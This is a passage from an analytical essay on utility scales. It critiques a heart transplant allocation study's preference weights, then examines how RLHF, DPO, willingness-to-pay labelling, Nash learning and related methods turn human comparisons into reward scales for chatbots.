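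Even how distance is scored affects the ratio. The study describes all six objectives as running from 0 to 1, but the mean weights reproduce the published utilities only if distance runs from −1 to 0. Scoring it from 0 to 1 would add 0.04 to every utility and raise the ratio from 0.66 to 0.69.

A better measure is how much of the gap between current practice and perfect hindsight a policy closes. For the new policy, this is

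(0.441 − 0.308) / (0.466 − 0.308) = 84%.

The greedy rule closes 77%. Changing the zero or unit of the scale would not affect these figures, because they are ratios of differences. However, they depend on the assumption that utility rises linearly with each objective. The participants never compared gambles, so we cannot tell from their answers whether equal steps on this scale would predict choices under risk.

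### Averaging 26 people

The participants came from academic communities. Fourteen of the 26 had doctorates, 16 were 35 or younger, and 15 lived in the American Northeast. Zilberstein and colleagues note that 26 is comparable to the number of large transplant centres in the country, but that doesn't make the participants representative of patients or the public. The AHP exercise was also open to anyone who chose to take part, but its participants included 138 patients or caregivers and 396 professionals from transplant hospitals.

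The averages are imprecise because so few people took part. The standard deviation across participants was 0.17 for the weight of life years and 0.20 for survival on the waiting list, which gives margins of error of about 0.07 and 0.08. Survival on the waiting list could easily rank first in a second sample.

Another 22 people, nearly half of the 48 who began, stopped after an average of 8.3 questions, and the team excluded them. If they left because they found the choices hard or objectionable, the study lost the people whom a linear model was least likely to fit. The participants who wrote explanations were more predictable than the group as a whole, which suggests that engagement affects predictability. The algorithm keeps a set of possible weights after every answer, so the team could have estimated rough weights for those who left early and compared them with the others' weights to see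 whether the two groups wanted different things.

The result also depends on how each person's weights are scaled before averaging. The team scaled them so that their squares added up to 1, then took the mean. Suppose one person cares only about life years and another cares equally about all six objectives. The first person's weights are 1 for life years and 0 for everything else. The second person's weights are 0.408 for each objective, which add up to 2.45. Averaging the two sets and rescaling the total to 1 gives life years a weight of 0.41. If each person's weights had added up to 1 before averaging, life years would have had a weight of 0.58.

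Scaling by squares therefore gives more influence to people who care about many objectives. It resembles the equal-variance rule described earlier, while making each person's weights add up to 1 resembles the 0–1 rule. Zilberstein and colleagues describe the average as maximising the participants' total welfare, which is true only once one of these scales has been chosen for everyone. They acknowledge that the weights could be combined in other ways, but do not report how the policy would change.

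### What the six objectives leave out

People can only weight the objectives on the list, and this list has none for children, who got almost a quarter of the weight in the AHP exercise. The simulation covers only adults. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that children in Britain will get much higher priority for suitable adult hearts from December, after doctors and families objected that children were waiting five times longer than adults. A seventh objective could measure children's access to hearts. Without it, nothing in the computer's objectives would protect children if a similar policy covered them.

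Priority for people who once donated an organ is harder to express as an outcome of the allocation system. Someone may think that living donors deserve a heart sooner as a matter of gratitude, even if this improves neither survival nor waiting times. That person values the order of patients for its own sake, so it is right to ask them which patient should come first.

The strongest case for asking about results comes from lung allocation, where choosing weights for patients produced a result that the network then had to correct. Messick reports that donor lungs travelled farther in the first year of the composite score than in the year before. In 2026 the network made an emergency change to the score's weights, partly to reduce that distance, according to HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network. The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), a patient group, had complained that patients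 could not tell when the change would come, and was concerned about how the agency had treated the lung committee's unanimous recommendations.

But asking about results would not necessarily have prevented this. Zilberstein's participants gave distance the smallest weight, and the policy built from their answers sends hearts 731 miles on average instead of 610. A longer journey can damage a heart, and people may reasonably have assumed that this harm already counted under life years. Longer journeys also cost more money and take more staff time. None of the six objectives measures these separately, so an agency that cares about them would have to add them to the list before asking anyone for weights.

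No such policy is imminent for hearts. In July 2025 HRSA told the network to pause work on the composite heart score until further notice. The heart committee decided to write to the board about its concerns, including the safety of adults and children waiting for a heart (OPTN, 2025).

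## Reward scales for language models: comparisons and willingness to pay

The transplant study could describe every outcome with six numbers, but no such list exists for what makes one chatbot answer better than another. Developers instead show people two answers to the same prompt (a user's question or request) and ask which is better. They train a reward model, a program that scores answers, to match these choices, and then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers. The scores usually put the answers to a single prompt in a sensible order, but developers cannot tell from the scores whether a better answer to one prompt makes up for a worse answer to another. When people want different things, the answer with the highest score also may not have the highest average utility.

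### From choices to scores

Developers usually fit a reward model with the logistic (Bradley–Terry) formula, setting the noise scale to 1. The gap between the rewards of two answers then equals the logarithm of the odds that people choose the better one. If they choose it 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 and the gap is log 3, or about 1.1. Most pairs in real datasets have only one recorded choice, so the reward model must estimate the odds from choices between similar answers.

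The chatbot then learns by trial and error to earn high rewards. A penalty for straying too far from its original behaviour limits how much it can exploit mistakes in the reward model. Developers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a shortcut that trains the chatbot on the choices without a separate reward model. It uses the same formula, so the same gaps in the data affect it.

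One of these gaps is the level of the rewards for each prompt. Adding 10 to the reward of every answer to one prompt changes no predicted choice. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives a numerical example about whether to keep or replace an engine. The engine's mileage corresponds to the prompt, and the two actions correspond to the answers. The last column shows the rewards the DPO formula recovers.

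| | True reward | Recovered reward |
|---|---|---|
| Low mileage, keep | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Low mileage, replace | −0.50 | −1.26 |
| High mileage, keep | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| High mileage, replace | −0.50 | −0.40 |

The recovered rewards have the correct gaps, 1.5 at low mileage and 0.7 at high mileage. But their levels are 0.76 too low at low mileage and 0.10 too high at high mileage, so keeping the engine wrongly looks better at high mileage than at low mileage.

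These constants don't matter when a chatbot only has to choose among answers to a single prompt. They would mislead a developer who compared rewards across prompts, for instance to find out which questions the chatbot answers worst.

### Two mistakes with the same reward gap

The unit of the scale causes more trouble, because it comes from the noise in people's choices. Suppose annotators compare two answers that differ only in an obvious spelling mistake, and choose the correct one 99% of the time. They also compare accurate medical advice with dangerous advice, and again choose the better answer 99% of the time. Both pairs get the same reward gap:

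log(0.99 / 0.01) = log 99 = 4.6.

The gap measures how reliably people notice the mistake, and both mistakes are easy to notice.

No realistic dataset could distinguish a gap of 10 from a gap of 20, because under the formula the first means one wrong choice in about 22,000 and the second one in 485 million. This weakens a possible defence of the formula, that people would choose the safe advice more than 99% of the time if it mattered more to them. Annotators also click the wrong button for reasons unrelated to the answers. If they do so once in every hundred comparisons, the estimated gap can't exceed about 4.6.

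This matters because improving a chatbot's answer to one prompt can worsen its answers to others. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) tracked 100 held-out examples through a DPO training run. The average fit improved, but 27% ended up with a worse fit than they started with. If training has to choose between improvements, these rewards put correcting two spelling mistakes (9.2 in total) ahead of correcting one piece of dangerous advice (4.6).

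Rescaling can create the same problem even when the rewards are right. For each prompt, some training methods subtract the answers' average reward from each answer's reward and divide by the standard deviation. Suppose a spelling prompt has two answers with rewards of 0 and 1, and a medical prompt has two answers with rewards of 0 and 100. The average and standard deviation are both 0.5 for the spelling prompt and both 50 for the medical prompt, so each pair of rewards becomes −1 and +1. One medical correction was worth 100 spelling corrections before the rescaling, but is worth only one afterwards.

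This applies the equal-variance rule to prompts instead of people. Giving every person an equal say has some appeal on grounds of fairness, but that reasoning doesn't justify giving a prompt about spelling as much influence as a prompt about medicine. Developers do have a practical reason to rescale, because a few prompts with very large rewards can make training unstable. Dividing all the rewards by the same number would keep them in a manageable range without changing any trade-off, though the largest would still dominate.

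Whitfill and Slocum prove which changes are safe. Two reward functions r and r′ express the same preferences between chatbots if and only if

r′(x, y) = a × r(x, y) + b(x),

where x is the prompt, y is the answer and a is above 0. The constant b can differ from prompt to prompt, but a has to be the same for all of them.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum also prove that no training method can always find the best chatbot if its only data are choices between answers to the same prompt. For example, suppose two chatbots differ on two prompts, with the first giving the better answer to a medical question and the second to a question about style. Two developers agree about which answer is better in each case, but one cares more about medicine and the other more about style. Their annotators would record the same choices, so any training method would give both developers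 the same chatbot, which would be wrong for one of them.

The proof assumes that choices contain no noise. Real choices are noisy, and the noise carries some information about strength of preference, so the theorem does not by itself rule out the usual method. The example of the two mistakes is the stronger objection to that method in practice. The proof also considers only a single developer's preferences, so it does not address disagreement among users.

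Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to ask people for the most they would be happy to pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. They then fit the rewards so that the gap between two answers is as close as possible to the stated amount w, by minimising the sum of

(r(x, better) − r(x, worse) − w)².

Five hired labellers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, made more than 25,000 of these judgements. They reported that stating an amount took only 6–10% longer than choosing. One high value was 6.34, for a proper explanation of data structures instead of a spreadsheet error message, and one low value was 0.13, for a slightly more formal definition of "nuclear family".

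The most direct test used pairs of chatbots that differed on only three prompts. A labeller gave a choice and an amount for each prompt, then said which chatbot was better overall. Training on the amounts picked the better chatbot in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for training on the choices alone. The two methods disagreed in only 48 cases. Training on the amounts gave the right answer in 44 of these, and training on the choices did so in 16. These totals each include 12 cases where either answer counted as right because the labeller found the chatbots equally good.

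This is reasonable evidence that the amounts contain information that choices lack. But each labeller gave both the amounts and the overall judgement, and may have reached the judgement by adding up their own amounts. Whitfill and Slocum also piloted several versions of the test and expanded one that had given promising results, so the true advantage is probably smaller than the measured one.

In a simulation, they replaced the labellers with an existing reward model, so that the strength of every preference was known exactly. Training on these strengths gave an average reward 50% higher than training on the choices, and did better after 2,000 steps than training on the choices did after 14,000. This is the gain when nobody makes a mistake in stating an amount. The next table shows the results of training a small language model on the real judgements.

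| | Choices only | Willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks the preferred answer higher | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, for differences in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| The same, for differences in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Neither method ranks answers much better than a coin toss overall. Using the amounts helps where labellers said the difference was large, but makes the model considerably worse on style. This is to be expected if training shifts effort from small improvements to large ones, and a developer who trusts the amounts should accept the trade-off. The Arena-Hard score rises by more than half, but from a very low base, and Whitfill and Slocum give no margins of error for this experiment. The size of the benefit also depends on how closely training keeps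 the model to its original behaviour. With the weakest restriction they tried, the first row becomes 50.0% against 65.0%, and with the strongest it is 34.0% for both.

### Is money a good yardstick?

The labellers never paid anything, but Whitfill and Slocum cite experimental work suggesting that hypothetical and real payments do not differ greatly. Uniform exaggeration would be harmless, because doubling every amount only doubles the common factor a. Exaggerating more for some improvements than for others would distort the trade-offs, for example if labellers named a large sum for medical safety because it seemed the proper thing to say. The labellers were also judging answers to other people's questions. Bad medical advice would not hurt them, so the amount they named may differ from what good advice is worth to the patient.

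The method assumes that $5 is worth five times as much as $1, which is plausible for small sums but much less so for large ones. Suppose someone with $1,000 would pay 10 cents to correct a spelling mistake and $900 for safe medical advice. In dollars, the advice is worth 9,000 times as much as the spelling correction. If the person's utility is the logarithm of their wealth, it is worth about 23,000 times as much, because each dollar is harder to give up when fewer remain. Willingness to pay would then understate the most serious errors, but counting both corrections as equal would understate them far more.

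The form of the question may matter too. Whitfill and Slocum ask what people would pay to move from the worse answer to the better one. In the coffee mug experiment, people wanted more than twice as much to give up a mug as others thought it was worth. Labellers who started with the better answer and were asked how much they would accept to lose it might well name a larger amount, and the increase might not be proportional across prompts.

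Wealth also affects the amounts, because a richer labeller may offer $10 for an improvement and a poorer one $1 even if they care about it equally. Whitfill and Slocum therefore divide each labeller's amounts by that labeller's standard deviation. They justify this with the theorem that multiplying the rewards by a constant changes nothing, but the theorem requires a single constant for the whole reward function, and here each labeller has their own. In the training data, no two labellers judged the same example. If one had mostly medical questions, with amounts that varied by about $20, and another had mostly questions of style, with amounts that varied by about 20 cents, a $20 improvement and a 20-cent improvement would both become 1. Assigning prompts at random would largely prevent this, but the division would still erase any real difference in how much labellers cared about good answers.

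(Some of the amounts were not sums of money at all. Labellers sometimes gave a reference improvement a value of 1 and judged others against it, and the dataset combines both kinds of judgement.)

Five people are also very few to decide what matters in a chatbot's answers. They agreed about 67% of the time on a small set of examples that several of them judged. The method is a promising way to find out which improvements are large, but these numbers are a weak basis for a chatbot that many people will use.

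### When annotators want different things

Annotators may disagree because they are in different situations, which the reward model usually has no information about. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this hidden context. They imagine a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps students with low incomes. Suppose 80% of students are well off and give an answer that mentions the grant a utility of 0.9 and an answer without it a utility of 1. The other 20% give these answers utilities of 1 and 0. Mentioning the grant has the higher average utility, 0.92 against 0.80, but it loses 80% of the comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out.

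Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when annotators compare every pair of answers equally often, the fitted rewards rank the answers by Borda count, the average share of comparisons each answer wins. This ranking can differ from both average utility and majority opinion. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer X to Y and Y to Z, while the other 40% prefer Y to Z and Z to X. X wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the other answers, so its Borda count is 60%. Y wins 40% of its comparisons with X and all of its comparisons with Z, an average of 70%, so it ranks above X even though most annotators prefer X.

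The fitted rewards are 1.24 for X, 1.55 for Y and 0 for Z. The reward model thus predicts that people will choose Y over X 58% of the time, but 60% choose X. Without Z in the data, X would have the higher reward, so including Z changes the winner even though everyone prefers Y to Z. The dreadful option E had the same effect on the 0–1 rule. People can also gain by misreporting their preferences under this rule. If the majority pretended that Y was worse than Z, Y's count would fall to 40% and their favourite, X, would win.

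The comparisons do not determine which answer has the highest average utility, so a better formula could not solve the whole problem. The last two columns of the table describe two populations that would make the same choices.

| Answer | Comparisons won | Average utility, first population | Average utility, second population |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Y | 70% | 0.94 | 0.46 |
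| Z | 20% | 0.20 | 0.36 |

In the first population, the majority gives X, Y and Z utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0, and the minority gives them 0, 1 and 0.5. In the second, the majority gives them 1, 0.1 and 0, and the minority gives them 0.8, 1 and 0.9. Y is a much better answer than X for the first population and a much worse one for the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that even unlimited comparisons cannot always recover the order of average utilities.

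They proposed a reward model that gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one, so that developers can see where hidden context matters. They tested it on a dataset in which annotators had judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, but the reward model was not given the criterion used for each pair. A standard reward model trained on the whole dataset scored a harmful answer above a safe one for 25.1% of prompts designed to trick chatbots. Scoring each answer near the bottom of its range reduced this to 13.4%, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. Using low scores in this way works well when a low score from anyone is a reason for caution. It would also favour mentioning the grant if the ranges matched the students' real utilities, since the lowest utility is 0.9 with the grant and 0 without it. But comparisons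 cannot always determine those ranges, for the same reason that they cannot always determine the averages.

### Preferences that no single score can fit

Combined choices can also form a cycle. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example in which two thirds of choices favour answer 1 over answer 2, two thirds favour 2 over 3, and two thirds favour 3 over 1. Each result requires a reward gap of log 2, or 0.69, for a total of 2.08. But the three gaps must add up to zero, because the cycle starts and ends at the same answer. A reward model therefore fits these data best by giving all three answers the same score, which predicts a 50% chance of either answer being chosen in each comparison.

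Dong and colleagues study how this depends on how much detail the reward model uses to represent an answer. With little detail, the model cannot distinguish some answers and has to give them the same reward. Adding detail lets it distinguish them, but the choices may then form circles that no set of scores can fit. Dong and colleagues divide the model's total misfit into a part due to missing detail and a part due to inconsistent choices. In tests on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and judgements of chatbot answers, adding detail reduced the first part and increased the second. The total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

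The division is useful, but the conclusion that too much detail makes the fit worse needs qualifying. A more detailed reward model can match a less detailed one by giving the same score to answers that the simpler model can't distinguish. Its best fit therefore can't be worse, and any increase in the total misfit presumably comes from how the researchers fitted or restricted the scores. In the circular example, the total is the same whether or not the reward model can distinguish answers 1 and 3. The firmer conclusion is that a more capable reward model won't remove the misfit caused by disagreement.

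### How much average utility comparisons can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how bad the result can be. They define a method's distortion as the highest average utility that any chatbot could achieve, divided by the average utility that the method achieves, in the worst possible case. Every person has a utility between 0 and 1 for each answer and makes noisy choices according to the logistic formula. The consistency of these choices is β, which is 1 divided by the noise scale. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

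(β / 2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β)).

| β | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 |

The guarantee gets worse as people become more consistent, because their choices then reveal less about how strongly they prefer one answer to another.

A case with β = 5 shows where the loss comes from. Suppose 10% of people give one special answer a utility of 1 and every other answer 0. The remaining 90% give the special answer 0 and every other answer 0.044. When the special answer is compared with another, the minority almost always chooses it, and the majority chooses it slightly less than half the time. These effects cancel, so every comparison splits 50–50 and the data don't distinguish the special answer from the others. Its average utility is 0.10, against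 0.04 for the others, but if there are many answers, a developer would be very unlikely to pick it.

Reward models do worse than this limit. For large β, their distortion can be about twice the unavoidable amount even when the chatbot is free to give any answer. It can grow exponentially with β when the chatbot has to stay close to its original behaviour. This happens because a reward model fits the most common comparisons best. If annotators mostly compare other answers with answer C, the model may rank A and B in the wrong order. The chatbot may still have to choose between A and B because it almost never gave C originally. Gölz and colleagues point out that Chatbot Arena fits its leaderboard rankings in the same way, so they also depend on which pairs people happen to compare.

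An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, reaches the limit exactly. It uses the share of people who prefer one answer to another, for every pair of answers, to look for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in more than half of comparisons. In the circular example, it gives each answer a third of the time. In the example with X, Y and Z, it always gives X, which beats both of the others. X is the better choice for the second population but not for the first, so a method with a lower worst-case loss can still give a worse answer in some cases.

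Distortion, like the ratio of 0.66 in the heart transplant study, depends on where the zero lies. Adding 1 to everyone's utilities in the case above would reduce the distortion from 2.5 to 1.06. The theory also assumes that everyone has the same β, which makes choice noise the common unit for comparing people. A careless annotator's strong preference therefore counts as a weak one. The results are good evidence that comparisons can hide a serious loss, but the numbers are meaningful only if everyone's scale has the same zero and the same noise.

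Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, use information that chatbots often have about their users, such as settings and earlier conversations. Their method extends the guarantee of Nash learning to every group on a list at once, even if the groups overlap. They tested it with people's ratings of four coffees, simulating one comparison per person. In the group that fared worst, the distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning.

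The distortion approaches 1 when nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite answer and the chatbot is free to give it. A chatbot that knew which students had low incomes could tell them about the grant. The method cannot help with differences that the listed groups do not capture. Brodkey and colleagues also needed ratings to measure how well a method based on comparisons worked, which is a little awkward.

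### Doing without a reward scale

Developers asked for comparisons instead of ratings because earlier researchers worried that ratings are noisy, that people use rating scales differently, and that giving a number takes more mental effort (Whitfill and Slocum). If one annotator rates two answers 5 and 6 out of 10 and another rates them 2 and 9, both will still choose the second answer. The experiments on health support this caution, since personal habits and the interviewer's first offer also affected those scores.

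Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, try to avoid a fixed reward scale altogether by judging a chatbot only on how often people prefer its answers to a rival's. This needs no zero, no unit and no comparison of different people's utilities, and it can handle circular preferences. By this standard, Nash learning is the best method for a chatbot that gives one answer, because the resulting chatbot wins at least half the time against any rival.

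Nash learning does poorly when the chatbot can offer several answers and let the user pick. If 51% of people prefer X and 49% prefer Y, it always produces X, so asking for ten answers produces ten copies of X. Cai and Zheng propose a training method that keeps the answers varied. With k answers, their method wins at least k/(k + 1) of the time against any rival that gives one answer, which is 67% for two answers and 90% for nine. They prove that no method can guarantee more. The user's choice then replaces most of the measurement of preferences. This seems an excellent solution for matters of taste, but it is riskier for medical advice, where the user may be unable to recognise the dangerous answer.

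Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, object to fixed rewards for a different reason. They argue that people judge an answer by comparing it with what the chatbot could have done instead, and judge an unfinished answer by imagining how it will continue. An annotator may prefer a partial maths solution that is on the right track but has produced nothing yet over one that has made some progress towards a dead end. A reward for the steps so far would favour the second. Kim and colleagues therefore score each step by its regret, the difference between the best result possible from that point and the result expected after the step.

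If they are right, the free constant for each prompt can matter. It cancels when people compare complete answers to one prompt. But when the chatbot learns from separate steps, each unfinished answer has its own constant, which carries over into the value of later steps. Regret deals with this by measuring every step against the best available alternative. The score then depends on what the annotator thinks was possible, much as loss aversion makes an answer depend on the reference point.

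Both approaches still need a common unit when training has to trade off performance on one prompt against performance on another. In an example from Whitfill and Slocum, one chatbot wins on two prompts out of three with improvements worth 0.2 each, and its rival wins on the third by correcting a medical error, an improvement worth 100. The first chatbot ranks higher if researchers count wins. Using regret would rank the second higher only if they could find out that correcting the medical error was worth 500 times as much as each of the other improvements.

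Developers could get this information without asking anyone for a number. The impossibility proof covers only choices between answers to the same prompt. An annotator could instead choose between two improvements, such as correcting the medical advice or correcting the spelling, and then between the medical correction and ten or a hundred spelling corrections. The labellers in the test with three prompts made a similar judgement when they said which chatbot was better overall. These choices would keep the main advantage of comparisons, since they do not depend on how a person uses a rating scale or on how much money they have. They would be harder to make than ordinary comparisons, and people would probably be inconsistent about large numbers of small improvements. But a few hundred such choices, spread across different kinds of prompt, could still show whether the rewards from ordinary comparisons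 give medical errors roughly the right weight.
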